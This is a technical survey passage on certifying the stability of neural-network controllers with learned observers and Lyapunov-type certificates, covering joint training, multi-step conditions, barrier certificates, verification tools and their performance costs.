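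Atassi and Khalil (1999), in *A separation principle for the stabilization of a class of nonlinear systems*, proved a stronger result for plants that contain one or more chains of integrators, such as a position whose derivative is a velocity. The full-state controller must make the target asymptotically stable, and the control input must stay bounded however large the state estimate becomes. A sufficiently fast high-gain observer then recovers the target's stability, the region of attraction and the trajectories. Atassi and Khalil (2001), in *A Separation Principle for the Control of a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, extended this to controllers that bring the system to a set instead of a point. The extension also requires the controller and the plant model to be locally Lipschitz, meaning that they have finite steepness on bounded regions. A fast enough observer can recover any given closed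 and bounded part of the original region of attraction, but one observer may not recover the whole region.

A neural policy with ReLU or tanh units and a clipped output meets these conditions on the controller, and a pendulum with a measured angle has the required chain structure. Separate design is therefore possible for some systems used to test neural certificates. But the theorems guarantee only that some sufficiently small ε exists. A certificate for a particular device needs a specific value of ε and has to allow for sampling and sensor noise.

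### What changes when the components are learned

The high-gain theorems rely on an observer whose error shrinks at a known rate that the designer can raise. An observer that is a trained network usually has no proved rate and no setting that raises it. Low error on test trajectories does not bound the error on the trajectories a new controller will produce.

Some properties can be built into the observer's design. Yang and colleagues use a network observer that simulates the plant and adds a learned correction, which is zero whenever the predicted and actual measurements agree. A correct estimate therefore stays correct, whatever the network's parameters, but this does not show that a wrong estimate improves. The estimation error also depends on the plant's state and input, because the true and simulated plants respond differently when their states differ. The second equation then contains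 x, so the block-triangular structure is lost.

An ordinary certificate for a controller assumes that the policy receives the exact state. If the policy's output changes sharply with the state, a small estimation error can change the control input enough to make the Lyapunov function V rise.

A small certified region makes this harder, because the state can leave it while the estimate is still poor. For the earlier plant x' = 2x + u, with u between −1 and 1, the clipped controller u = −1.5x stabilizes the system from every recoverable state, |x| < 1, if it knows x exactly. Suppose x = 0.9 but the estimate is 0.5 for one step. The input is then −0.75 and the next state is 1.05, which is unrecoverable even if all later estimates are exact. If the observer instead outputs zero for its first three steps, the state doubles three times, and only starting states with |x| < 1/8 remain recoverable.

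Teel and Praly's gap between c and c + 1 provides such room, but keeping a gap inside a fixed certified region shrinks the set of allowed starting states. For a quadratic V in six dimensions, allowing only starting states with V below half its certified level leaves one eighth of the region's volume.

### Robustness to bounded error as a substitute

A designer might try to separate the two proofs by making the controller's certificate allow for estimation error. Suppose a verifier proves that V falls for every state in the certified region, except near the target, and for every error of size at most Δ. Any observer that keeps its error below Δ would then be acceptable. *Semi-global Output Feedback Stabilization of Non-Minimum Phase Nonlinear Systems* (2016) uses a condition of this kind, known as input-to-state stability, in which V falls whenever the state is large enough compared with the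 error.

The reply is sound, and Khalil and Praly's general argument has the same structure. They choose a tolerance Δ that the full-state controller can withstand, and a time T before which no admissible input can drive the state out of a larger safe region. The observer has to bring its error below Δ by time T. If the error then goes to zero, the state converges to the target. This restores a form of separation, in which the two designs share only Δ, T, and the limits on state and input. For a learned system, those numbers have to be proved, and the proof has several drawbacks.

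If the estimation error stays below Δ but doesn't shrink to zero, the state may never converge to the target. For the system x' = 2x + u with the controller u = −1.5x̂, the next state is 0.5x + 1.5e, so the proof guarantees only that |x| eventually falls to about 3Δ. With an error of 0.1, the state can stay 0.3 from the target, nearly a third of the way to the edge of the recoverable region.

**Region size.** A constant bound on the observer error also makes the certified region smaller than necessary, because it ignores that the error shrinks. In the finite-escape example, an error that stays below Δ is harmless where |x| < 1/Δ, because x²Δ is then smaller than |x|. If the observer proof supplies only the bound Δ = e(0), the separate proofs cover x(0)e(0) < 1, whereas the true condition is x(0)e(0) < 1 + k. With k = 10 and e(0) = 2, the separate proofs cover positive x(0) only below 0.5,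 although the system converges from every positive x(0) below 5.5.

For a plant with six states, the robust controller check covers six states and six estimation errors. The observer check must also cover every admissible input, including inputs the controller would never choose. The designer can shrink the controller check by replacing the errors with their largest effect on the input, which is Δ times the policy's steepness. A planar quadrotor with two rotors then needs eight variables (six states and two input changes) instead of twelve. But this treats every input change up to that size as possible, so a steep policy may fail the check even if the real errors are harmless.

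The tolerance cannot be smaller than the error that remains because of sensor noise. For noise of size μ, Khalil and Praly bound the eventual error of a high-gain observer by c₁ε + c₂μ/ε, where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The best ε gives a bound of 2√(c₁c₂μ), so reducing the noise by a factor of 100 reduces this bound only by a factor of ten. Reducing ε further makes the observer faster but increases the bound. Battilotti (2021) concludes from earlier work that high-gain observers cannot converge from a larger set of initial errors without becoming more sensitive to noise.

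Despite these drawbacks, separate proofs may be worthwhile when parts will be replaced. If a new sensor comes with an observer that meets the same bounds, the controller's proof remains valid. When the controller and observer will always be used together, a certificate over the joint state and estimation error can account for the error shrinking and so cover starting states that the separate proofs miss.

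## Training controller, observer and certificate together

When no separation principle applies, an engineer can still treat the plant, observer and controller as one system. Its state is the pair (x, e) of true state and estimation error, and a single function V(x, e) must decrease at every step. In 2024, Yang and colleagues trained a neural controller, a neural observer and such a V together. They knew of no earlier work that had done this with formal guarantees for general nonlinear plants.

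### One system with twice as many states

Let the plant be x' = f(x, u), with sensors that measure y = h(x). The observer in the linear separation principle, known as a Luenberger observer, corrects its simulation of the plant with a fixed gain. Yang and colleagues replace the gain with a network φ:

x̂' = f(x̂, u) + φ(x̂, y − h(x̂)) − φ(x̂, 0).

The last two terms cancel when the measurements agree. Unlike a fixed gain, the correction can vary with the estimated state.

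The controller receives both the estimate x̂ and the measurement y. For a linear plant, the optimal controller needs only the estimate. In a nonlinear plant, different true states can share the same estimate, and the measurement helps the controller distinguish them. For example, a pendulum's estimated state may be zero at start-up regardless of its true state, while an angle sensor already shows which way it leans.

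With e = x̂ − x, these equations map each pair (x, e) to the next. The Lyapunov conditions and the exemption outside the certified region S are unchanged, but V now has twice as many inputs. This makes verification much harder, because halving every side of a box gives 16 pieces in four dimensions and 256 in eight.

The plant x' = 2x + u from earlier sections shows how such a certificate works. Suppose a sensor measures x, the observer's correction is 1.5 times the mismatch, and u = −1.5x̂. Then

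x' = 0.5x − 1.5e and e' = 0.5e.

The sum x² + e² is not a valid V, because it rises from 1 to 2.5 when x = 0 and e = 1. A weight above 4 on e² fixes this. With V = x² + 8e², the state may move away from the target for a while, but the error term falls by more than x² rises. If u must stay between −1 and 1, this V certifies all pairs (x, e) with x² + 8e² < 0.39. The state can start up to 0.62 from the target if the estimate is exact, and the estimate can be wrong by up to 0.22 if the state is at the target.

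An operator cannot compute V while the system runs, because e is unknown. To use the certificate, they need to know in advance that the starting pair lies in the certified region. If they always start the observer at x̂ = 0, then e = −x and V = 9x², so the certificate covers only |x| < 0.21.

### Why the observer needs its own loss

The training loss adds an observer term to the loss used for full measurements. This term sums the distances between x̂' and x' over random pairs (x, e) in the box. Yang and colleagues found that without it, training easily diverges and the observer becomes unstable.

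The loss on the decrease condition probably contributes to this, because it penalizes only the smaller of the violation and the gap ρ − V. Suppose the observer in the example has not yet learned any correction, so the error doubles at each step. Take V = x² + 8e², ρ = 0.39 and x = 0. For errors between about 0.11 and 0.22, the gap is smaller than the violation, so a gradient step raises V and leaves the observer unchanged. Larger errors are already outside S and add nothing to the loss. Training can therefore reduce the violation by excluding most wrong estimates from S instead of correcting them. The separate loss term for the observer gives it a gradient at all of these errors.

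Accurate one-step predictions do not guarantee that the observer's errors shrink either. For a frictionless cart with a position sensor, suppose the position and velocity errors are sampled independently. The position mismatch then gives no information about the velocity error, so the one-step loss is lowest when the observer corrects only the position estimate. An error in the velocity estimate would never shrink, and no V can decrease along such a trajectory. The decrease condition therefore has to make the observer correct the velocity too.

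As with full measurements, Yang and colleagues use the LQR's Lyapunov function to choose which states S should grow to include, but here they add a quadratic term in the error e. This term gives more weight to errors that would normally be smaller under the corresponding linear observer.

### A pendulum and a quadrotor

The pendulum's sensor measures only the angle, and its motor's torque is limited to a third of mgl, the largest torque that gravity exerts. The motor can therefore hold the pendulum still only within about 19.5 degrees of upright. V is quadratic, the controller has three layers of eight units, and the observer has two. Verification took 94 seconds.

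The planar quadrotor must stay one metre above the ground. Its lidar sensor measures distance along six rays, up to five metres. The model omits horizontal position, which doesn't affect the readings. That leaves four states (height, tilt and their rates) and four estimation errors.

A single scan is enough to recover height and tilt, but their rates of change have to be estimated from successive scans. When the quadrotor is level at the target height, the rays at 27 degrees to either side both measure 1.12 metres. If it tilts by 0.1 radians, they measure 1.07 and 1.19 metres. These measurements are not polynomial functions of the state, so Yang and colleagues note that sum-of-squares methods cannot handle them.

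The gradient search always found violations of the earlier condition, which requires V to fall throughout the box. With the new condition, training soon reached a point where the search found none, and the proof took 8.9 hours. In simulation, the quadrotor also reached its target height from most other states in the box. One of Yang and colleagues' simulations starts with a height estimate that is off by half a metre, ten times the largest height error in the box.

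Shi and colleagues trained on the same two tasks with certified training, which reduces the verifier's bounds over boxes of states. Their comparison gives these results:

| | Pendulum, 2024 method | Pendulum, certified training | Quadrotor, 2024 method | Quadrotor, certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified volume | 6.26 | 12.23 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Training time | 7.3 min | 11.8 min | 7.5 min | 2.0 h |
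| Verification from the whole box | 94 s | 49 s | 8.9 h | Unfinished after 12 h |
| Verification from the training boxes | – | 5.3 s | – | 0.8 h |

With lidar, the verifier finished within 12 hours only when it started from the saved training boxes. Training ended with 20 million boxes, of which about 1.2 million still failed. The verifier then checked 2.7 billion smaller boxes, more than 2,000 for each failed box, compared with roughly 120 for the quadrotor with full measurements. Even so, training and verification together took 2.8 hours instead of 9.

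The two groups' quadrotors may differ slightly, because Shi and colleagues list four lidar rays where Yang and colleagues describe six.

The published pendulum volumes are inconsistent with the stated torque limit, a third of mgl. Shi and colleagues list a box with angles up to 126 degrees and speeds up to 2.2 radians per second. Under that limit, the pendulum cannot return to upright from any state in the box with a tilt of more than about 50 degrees, even without friction. So at most 40 percent of the box is recoverable, but the published volume of 12.23 is 52 percent of it. Yang and colleagues used a box of this size for an easier version of the pendulum, with a torque limit of 1.36 mgl, and the published volumes may belong to that version.

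### How a region can grow 164-fold and stay tiny

The quadrotor's box has a volume of about 0.001, because most of its sides are short. For example, the height spans 0.2 metres and the error in the height estimate spans 0.1 metres. The new region has a volume of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is about 0.1 percent of the box, while the older region filled about 0.0007 percent.

As with the six-state quadrotor, the volume ratio exaggerates the difference in width. In eight dimensions, a region with 164 times the volume is only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction, since 1.9⁸ is about 170.

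V is quadratic, so its sublevel sets are ellipsoids, and an ellipsoid inside an eight-dimensional box can fill at most 1.6 percent of it. If the new region were an ellipsoid aligned with the axes and in proportion to the box, it would reach 72 percent of the way to each face. It would then cover heights up to 7 centimetres from the target, but only when the tilt, both rates and all four estimation errors were zero. An error in any coordinate would narrow the range allowed for the others.

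The gain is therefore large for verification but modest for practical flight, because the certified region still covers only small disturbances around level flight with a nearly correct state estimate.

### What the proofs assume

Yang and colleagues assume that the plant and sensor equations are exact and the sensors have no noise. The only uncertainty is in the initial state and the initial estimate. Shi and colleagues use the same setting.

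These assumptions matter more here than when the full state is measured, because the observer uses the plant model to predict the next state. If the model is wrong, even an exact estimate becomes inexact. Sensor noise has a similar effect, because the observer corrects its estimate as if the noise were estimation error. In the scalar example, a constant sensor error of 0.01 produces an estimation error of 0.03 and keeps the state 0.09 away from the target.

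A certificate that requires V to decrease at a rate κ can tolerate some noise, as it can other disturbances. A verifier would have to prove, for the particular sensor and observer, that noise never adds more than κρ to V in one step. Yang and colleagues leave images and point clouds to future work. With a camera, the function h in the proof would have to predict every pixel from the state.

### Recurrent controllers for linear plants

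If the plant is linear and its matrices are known, training can be restricted to controllers that stabilize it. A neural network can still be useful here, because a nonlinear controller can do better than a linear one when the cost isn't quadratic. *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2021) uses a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. This state lets the controller combine past measurements, so it needs no separate observer.

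Their V is quadratic in the plant's state and the controller's memory together, with coefficient matrix P. As in Yin and colleagues' test for a fixed policy, quadratic constraints bound the output of each activation function. The resulting matrix inequality is convex when the controller is fixed, but if the controller can change too, the inequality contains products of P and the controller's parameters, which make it nonconvex.

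Gu and colleagues rewrite the inequality so that it contains both P and its inverse Q, then replace P with a lower bound that is linear in Q. For a single number, the bound is

1/q ≥ 2p̄ − p̄²q,

where p̄ is the value of 1/q from the previous round. The two sides are equal at q = 1/p̄. Because the bound never exceeds the true value, every controller that passes is stable, though some stable controllers fail.

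After each reinforcement learning update, a semidefinite program moves the parameters to the nearest point that satisfies the inequality. The new P then becomes the starting point for the next bound, so the set of allowed controllers changes as training proceeds.

The method extends to uncertain and nonlinear plants by bounding the part of the plant that the linear model leaves out. On six simulated tasks, including a pendulum, a cartpole and a 39-bus power grid, all the trajectories shown for its controllers converged. With ordinary policy gradient training, trajectories from some starting states diverged on every task except vehicle steering, where the plant is stable without control. Each result is based on three runs.

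*Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues, 2022) removes the approximation for linear plants. A change of variables makes the inequality convex without excluding any controller that satisfies the original. The convex inequality still excludes stable controllers that cannot be certified with a quadratic V and the bounds on the activation functions.

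### Learning a response to surprises

Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021), in *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*, avoid the projection step. They start from a stable linear controller and observer and add a trainable system Q:

u = −Kx̂ + Q(y − Cx̂).

Q receives only the difference between the actual and expected measurements, called the surprise. In a linear plant, the estimation error does not depend on the input, so Q cannot affect the surprises it receives. In the scalar example, the estimation error e halves at every step whatever Q does. Since no feedback passes through Q, the whole system is stable as long as Q is stable.

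"Stable" here means that the effect of Q's starting state decays exponentially and that a change in Q's input changes its output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Wang and colleagues also prove the converse, that any controller giving the closed loop these two properties can be written in this form with a suitable Q. The result covers plants with disturbances and sensor noise, whose effects on the state and input stay within a bounded multiple of their size.

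Q is a recurrent equilibrium network, a recurrent network whose layers can be defined by an equation that must be solved for their outputs. A fixed formula turns any list of numbers into weights that make this network stable, so ordinary gradient descent can change the numbers freely. A large enough network can approximate any suitable Q for bounded inputs, although training may not find the best one.

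They tested the method on a linearized cartpole, using measurements of the cart's position and the pole's angle. It reached the lowest cost of the methods they compared. It was also faster than Gu and colleagues' projection, and the gap grew with the size of the network. With 20 neurons, a training pass took 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.64 for the projection. With 140 neurons, the times were 0.18 and 36.8 seconds. An LSTM, a common recurrent network, reached a similar final cost when used as Q, but without a guarantee of stability.

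This guarantee covers every starting state, so it cannot hold for an unstable linear plant with hard input limits. Wang and colleagues heavily penalize inputs above 2 in one of their tasks but do not forbid them. Yang and colleagues enforce the limits exactly and obtain a certified region instead of a global guarantee. The cartpole guarantee applies only to the linearized equations, not to the real cartpole's nonlinear motion.

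### Disturbances, nonlinear plants and learned models

Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, handle disturbances and errors in the plant model together. They replace the Lyapunov function with a storage function, which may rise when a disturbance acts on the system. In one version, its total rise is at most the integral of γ²|d|² − |z|², where d is the disturbance and z is an output that should stay small. If the storage function starts at zero, the energy in z is at most γ² times the energy in d. They demonstrate the method on a pendulum and on a flexible rod on a cart, without needing a stable controller to start from.

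Extending the surprise-based design to nonlinear plants is harder because the estimation error can then depend on the input and create feedback through Q. *Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems (Extended Version)* (2023) addresses this extension and aims to keep training unconstrained. *React to Surprises* (2025) relies on additional assumptions about the initial controller and observer. The cost in its first example penalizes large inputs, heavily above a threshold, and does not reward stability. Training reduced this cost substantially, and the simulated system remained stable.

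Some work also replaces the known plant equations with a model learned from data. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* proves stability for a controller based on such a model, but the controller receives the full state and so needs no observer.

*Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties* (2025) gives conditions on observers for systems built from recurrent networks. Under these conditions, a quadratic function of the estimation error e changes by at most −‖e‖² + ‖w‖² per step, where w is the disturbance and the norms are weighted. The function therefore falls whenever ‖e‖ exceeds ‖w‖. The result holds only while the inputs to the network's units stay within a chosen range, and a wider range weakens the bounds on the units' nonlinearity that the proof can use.

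## Certifying fixed policies with more flexible certificates

Joint training can repair a policy, but it may also remove some of the qualities that made the policy worth deploying. Long and colleagues instead keep the policy fixed and relax the condition on V. An ordinary Lyapunov function must decrease at every step, but theirs may rise temporarily as long as a weighted average of its values over several future steps is below its current value. This suits value functions, which can rise because of discounting, and tasks such as swinging up a pendulum, where the system has to move away from its target before reaching it.

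### Averaging V over future steps

Let x_1, …, x_M be the next M states after x. V is a generalized Lyapunov function if it is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and every other state x has nonnegative weights σ_1, …, σ_M that average at least 1 and satisfy

(σ_1V(x_1) + … + σ_MV(x_M))/M < V(x).

With M = 1 and a weight of 1, this is the ordinary decrease condition. Long and colleagues took the definition from work by Fürnsinn and colleagues on model predictive control.

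The map from (x1, x2) to (0.5 x1 + 2 x2, 0.5 x2) shows how averaging helps. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value function J rises from 10.76 to 10.85 on the first step from (0, 1), so J is not an ordinary Lyapunov function. J then falls to 7.33 on the second step, so the average of the two future values is 9.09, which is below 10.76. With M = 2 and equal weights, J satisfies this averaged decrease condition from every other nonzero state too.

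The condition implies convergence because at least one of the next M states must have a lower V than x. Otherwise, the weighted average of their values would be at least V(x). Moving to the state with the lowest V and repeating the argument from there gives a sequence of states along which V keeps falling. V shrinks to zero along this sequence by the same argument as for ordinary Lyapunov functions. The states in between also converge if one step multiplies the distance from the target by at most L ≥ 1, because they are then at most L^(M−1) times as far away as the preceding state in the sequence. This bound requires a limit on the policy's steepness, which excludes policies that switch abruptly between two inputs.

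The published proof also assumes that a state with a lower V is closer to the target, which is false in general. For example, on the first step from (0, 1), V = x1² + 8 x2² falls from 8 to 6 while the distance to the target grows from 1 to 2.06. The theorem still holds, because the proof can use small sublevel sets of V, which lie close to the target, instead of distance.

When the weights are the same at every state and average exactly 1, V also yields an ordinary Lyapunov function:

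W(x) = V(x) + c_1V(x_1) + … + c_(M−1)V(x_(M−1)),

where c_i is the sum of the weights after step i, divided by M. In one step, W changes by exactly the weighted average minus V(x), which is negative. In the example, W is J(x) + ½J(x_1), and it falls from 16.19 to 14.52. If all the weight is on step M, W is the plain sum of V over M states, the same construction that Bof and colleagues used to prove that certificates exist.

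Long and colleagues propose a different sum, with c_i = β^i and β below a limit set by the smallest weight. This sum can increase from one step to the next. One example is the map from (x1, x2) to (2 x2, 0), with V equal to the squared distance from the origin and weights of 0.4 and 1.6. Their rule requires β < 0.2, so their sum rises from less than 1.8 to 4 on the first step from (0, 1). With c_1 = 0.8, W falls from 4.2 to 4 on the same step.

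Averaging therefore lets a simple V replace a complicated W, whose extra terms come from simulating the closed loop. It doesn't make more systems stable, or certifiable in principle.

If the weights can vary freely from state to state, all the weight can go on the lowest future value, so the condition only requires one of the next M values to be lower than the current one. This is easier to satisfy when M is large. On the first map, squared distance goes from 1 to 4.25, 4.06, 2.27, 1.004 and 0.39, so it passes with M = 5. Once M is large enough that every trajectory gets closer to the target than it started within M steps, squared distance always passes, and checking the certificate amounts to simulating the system.

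### The discount bound for the linear example

For the plant x' = 2x + u with cost x² + u², the optimal policy is stable when γ exceeds 1/3, but the one-step matrix test certifies stability only when γ exceeds 0.8090. Long and colleagues report that a two-step version lowers this bound to 0.6229, with weights of 1.54 and 0.46. Larger values of M bring the bound closer to 1/3. Finding the best weights is a nonconvex problem, so they use a grid search for small M and random sampling with local refinement for larger M.

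These bounds need independent confirmation because the theorem is wrong as printed. With weights of 0.4 and 1.6, its matrix inequalities also hold for γ = 0.2, where the state grows by 38 percent per step. One term in the inequalities for later steps has the opposite sign from the one the proof requires.

### Reinforcement learning policies on sampled states

For nonlinear systems, Long and colleagues start from the critic J that the learning algorithm trained along with the policy, and add a residual network φ:

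V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + 0.01‖x‖².

This V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, whatever the networks' parameters. Because of the absolute values, the residual can raise V but never lower it. Another network outputs the M weights at each state, scaled so that they average 1. Training simulates the fixed policy for M steps from random states and penalizes each state unless the weighted average is at least 2 percent below V(x). It updates only φ and the weight network. The method needs simulated trajectories but not the plant's equations.

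The pendulum has to swing up with at most a fifth of the largest torque gravity exerts. In the other task, a cart must swing a pole up and return to the centre of its track. Long and colleagues tested policies from three algorithms: PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC), and TD-MPC, which plans with a learned model.

| Task | Policies | M | Test states | Radius of excluded ball | States that satisfied the condition |
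|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | PPO, SAC, TD-MPC | 15 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 100% |
| Cart-pole swing-up | SAC, TD-MPC | 20 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 100% |

The table omits PPO on the cart-pole because that policy failed to stabilize the system from some starting states. Training a certificate took about 40 minutes for the pendulum and four hours for the cart-pole.

The test states cover the full swing-up, but a sampled check can miss violations. If the 10,000 states were independent and uniformly distributed, a perfect score means with 95 percent confidence that less than about 0.03 percent of the pendulum's state space violates the condition. A region that size would still have almost four times the area of the excluded ball. For the cart-pole, the corresponding limit is 0.0003 percent.

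The cart-pole's excluded ball is also fairly large. It includes the state where the cart is at the centre and the pole is motionless but leaning by almost 29 degrees. Even a proof for every state outside the ball would show only that trajectories enter the ball and return whenever they leave it.

To prove the condition over a region, a verifier would have to bound 15 or 20 successive passes through the policy and plant, together with V and the weight network. Long and colleagues acknowledge that formally verifying such combinations remains computationally challenging. They also don't know how to find the smallest M that works for a given system.

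### Formal proofs when the controller can change

Long and colleagues did obtain formal proofs with the multi-step condition, but for small controllers that they trained together with V. They adapted the loss of Yang and colleagues, fixed the weights in advance to make verification easier, and used α,β-CROWN to check that at least one of two statements holds at every state in the box B:

- the weighted average is at least a set fraction below V(x), and the next M states are all in B;
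- V(x) ≥ ρ.

Trajectories can now leave the region S where V is below ρ. With the weights of 0.4 and 1.6 used for M = 2, V could rise almost fivefold in one step. But within M steps V must fall below its value before the trajectory left, which returns the trajectory to S, where the condition applies again. Every state in S therefore still converges, and no trajectory from S ever leaves B. An engineer who needs a region that trajectories never leave can use the smaller set inside S where W is below ρ.

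| System | States | Region, M = 1 | Region, M = 2 | Region, M = 3 | Increase from M = 1 to M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 | 109% |
| Path tracking | 2 | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 | 10% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 | 10% |

A larger M also made verification slower, because the verifier had to bound more intermediate states.

The one-step results differ greatly from those in earlier studies. For a pendulum with the same torque limit and box, Yang and colleagues certified a region of 239 and Shi and colleagues one of 505. Even with M = 3, the new region is less than half of 239. On the quadrotor, however, the M = 1 region is about 31 times the 3.29 that Yang and colleagues certified in a box of similar size. Details of training evidently matter more than M. Long and colleagues averaged each volume over ten sampling trials, which reduces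 the error in measuring a region but not the variation between training runs. The 10 percent gains could be within that variation.

### Reaching a goal without entering an unsafe region

Some tasks don't require convergence to a point. A spacecraft that docks has to reach a goal region without entering an unsafe one. Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, certify such tasks with one function V and two thresholds, α > β:

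- V ≤ β at every starting state;
- V ≥ α at every unsafe state;
- V falls by at least ε > 0 in one step from every state outside the goal where V ≤ β.

As in Dawson and colleagues' certificate, a falling V keeps the system out of the unsafe region. V also has a lower bound, so it cannot keep falling by ε forever, and the system must reach the goal in finite time. The certificate does not cover what happens after that, so the verifier does not have to check the states around the target where an ordinary V hardly decreases.

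The losses for these conditions come from Mandal, Amir and colleagues' *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024). Wang and colleagues, whose own method trains the policy and certificate together, describe this earlier approach as doing the same, although its title suggests that the controllers were already trained.

The 2024 proofs assume that the plant follows its equations exactly. Wang and colleagues allow each coordinate of the next state to differ from its predicted value by up to δ, and require V to fall for every next state within that range. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance and falls by ε at the predicted next state, it falls by at least ε − Lδ at the actual one, so a less steep V tolerates a larger δ.

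They compared three ways of training for robustness to disturbances. One limits the steepness of V directly, another adds the margin Lδ to the required decrease in V, and the third uses a gradient search to find the disturbance that raises V the most. After training, the verifier Marabou found the largest δ it could certify for each model. They then ran simulations from 10,000 starting states, choosing the disturbance at every step to make V as high as possible.

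| Training | Pendulum: certified δ | Pendulum: success at δ = 0.01 | Docking: certified δ | Docking: success at δ = 0.03 | Docking: success at δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.0015 | 39% | 0.0094 | 41% | 34% |
| Limited steepness | 0.0084 | 70% | 0.0172 | 100% | 83% |
| Steepness margin | 0.0033 | 69% | 0.0156 | 100% | 86% |
| Worst disturbance found | 0.0078 | 89% | 0.0131 | 51% | 17% |

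Limiting steepness increased the certified δ by a factor of 5.6 on the pendulum and 1.8 on docking. The limit alone guarantees a much smaller δ than the verifier, Marabou, certifies. On the pendulum, a steepness of 3 and a required drop of 0.005 guarantee a δ of only about 0.0012, a seventh of what Marabou certified. Training against the worst disturbance found worked well for disturbances close in size to those used in training, but on docking it did worse than the baseline at δ = 0.05.

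With random disturbances of up to 0.05, every model succeeded from every starting state on both tasks, including the pendulum baseline that succeeded only 39 percent of the time against chosen disturbances a fifth as large.

The docking policies had two layers of 20 units and the pendulum policies had two of 128, much larger than the eight-unit layers in most of the joint stability proofs. But some training attempts failed. Wang and colleagues raised the required drop until the certificate could no longer be learned, then searched for settings of each robust method that still converged, allowing up to 12 hours per run. They found that limiting steepness too strictly made convergence difficult.

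### Stability proofs for fixed controllers

Yarbrough and colleagues keep the controller fixed. Their tool, Hyperlyve, works in continuous time and trains a V made of ReLU units, which is linear on each of many polytopes (regions with flat sides). Hyperlyve finds these polytopes by starting in one and crossing its sides into the neighbouring ones. Deeper layers divide each polytope further, and separate processors can handle these subdivisions without sharing information.

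On each polytope, V reaches its minimum at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to determine whether V is positive. The gradient of V is constant on each polytope, so the verifier has to bound only the closed loop's velocity rather than V and the velocity together, which keeps the bounds tight near the target. Hyperlyve excludes only the states whose coordinates are all below 10⁻⁶ in absolute value, whereas the two-stage method of Li and colleagues excludes a region with a rescaled radius of about 0.1.

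Two of the test systems have neural controllers. The pendulum controller has two layers of six tanh units, and the controller for the two-link robot arm has four layers of 64. Both were fixed before the search for V began, but the arm controller was trained with a contraction metric, another kind of stability certificate, so its result is weak evidence about policies trained without regard to stability. The table gives the total time to find and prove a certificate, with a limit of one hour per run.

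| Method | Pendulum | Two-link arm |
|---|---|---|
| FOSSIL, which trains a polynomial V and checks it with dReal | 703 s | Timed out |
| LyZNet, which trains a neural V and checks it with dReal | 318 s | Timed out |
| Two-stage method of Li and colleagues | 595 s | No usable certificate |
| Hyperlyve | 11 s | 3,194 s |

On the arm, the two-stage method certified an extremely small region in two runs and nothing in the others. The methods used different networks and certified different regions, so the differences in their run times are not due to the verifiers alone. Yarbrough and colleagues also ran three verifiers on the same V. For the pendulum, Hyperlyve took 6.5 seconds, Vibecheck 6.9 and α,β-CROWN 14.7. For the arm, Hyperlyve took 143 seconds, while the other two timed out after an hour. The complete search on the arm took 3,194 seconds, so most of that time went into training V and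 rejecting earlier candidates.

Hyperlyve also handled epidemic models with up to ten states, all in under 80 seconds. These models have no neural controller, but they show that the number of states alone doesn't determine the difficulty. The ten-state V had 107 polytopes, compared with 3,010 for the four-state arm.

Yarbrough and colleagues claim to certify the whole box, but a decreasing V does not establish this by itself. The proof guarantees convergence only from a sublevel set that trajectories cannot leave. One of their tests is the earlier polynomial system with no polynomial Lyapunov function, with both coordinates between −10 and 10. Its trajectory from (1, 10) climbs to about 810, far outside the box where they checked V. The claim does hold for the epidemic models, because infection levels that start between 0 and 1 stay there.

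### Why verification is hard even for a fixed policy

Yarbrough and colleagues show that even deciding whether a ReLU network is zero at the target and positive everywhere else is co-NP-complete. They also show that this check becomes easy given the corners of all the polytopes, but there may be exponentially many corners.

Checking the decrease condition is also co-NP-complete, even when V is already known to be positive. The difficulty can come from the dynamics on a single polytope. Earlier work showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a quadratic function is ever nonnegative on a polytope. Yarbrough and colleagues choose a V that, on the polytope, rises at rate 1 along every coordinate, and they divide the terms of the quadratic among the components of the velocity. The rate of change of V then equals the quadratic, so checking for decrease determines whether the quadratic is ever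 nonnegative. They do not explain how to keep this V positive on the rest of the region.

This is a worst-case result, and many practical cases are easier. Certified training searches for controllers whose proofs are easy, which is not possible with a fixed policy.

Hyperlyve found the most polytopes in a reinforcement learning policy for aircraft, with eight inputs and two layers of 256 units. It found all 6.4 million in under 16 minutes, while two competing tools timed out after an hour. Yarbrough and colleagues used this policy only to test how fast Hyperlyve finds polytopes, and did not attempt a stability proof for it.

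## What certifiability costs in control performance

Joint training changes a controller until a proof succeeds, which can make it worse at its task. Studies often merge four different drawbacks. First, the controller may incur a higher cost, or earn less reward, from the states it handles. Second, it may handle fewer states. Third, it may use more effort or settle more slowly, which can matter even if the cost function ignores it. Fourth, training and verification take computing time, but this time is spent before deployment, and a controller that took hours to verify may still perform as well as any other.

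### When a decrease condition raises the running cost

Take the plant x' = 2x + u with cost x² + u² and no discount. The best controller is u = −1.618x, which multiplies the state by 0.382 at each step, and its total cost from x is 4.236x². Now require V = x² to fall by at least a fraction κ per step. The best controller already lowers V by 85.4 percent, so the requirement changes nothing until κ exceeds 0.854. Above that, the best allowed controller multiplies the state by c = √(1 − κ), and its total cost is

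x²(1 + (2 − c)²)/(1 − c²).

| Required fall in V per step | Controller | State multiplied by | Cost from x = 1 | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 85.4% | −1.618x | 0.382 | 4.236 | 0 |
| 90% | −1.684x | 0.316 | 4.26 | 0.6% |
| 96% | −1.8x | 0.2 | 4.42 | 4% |
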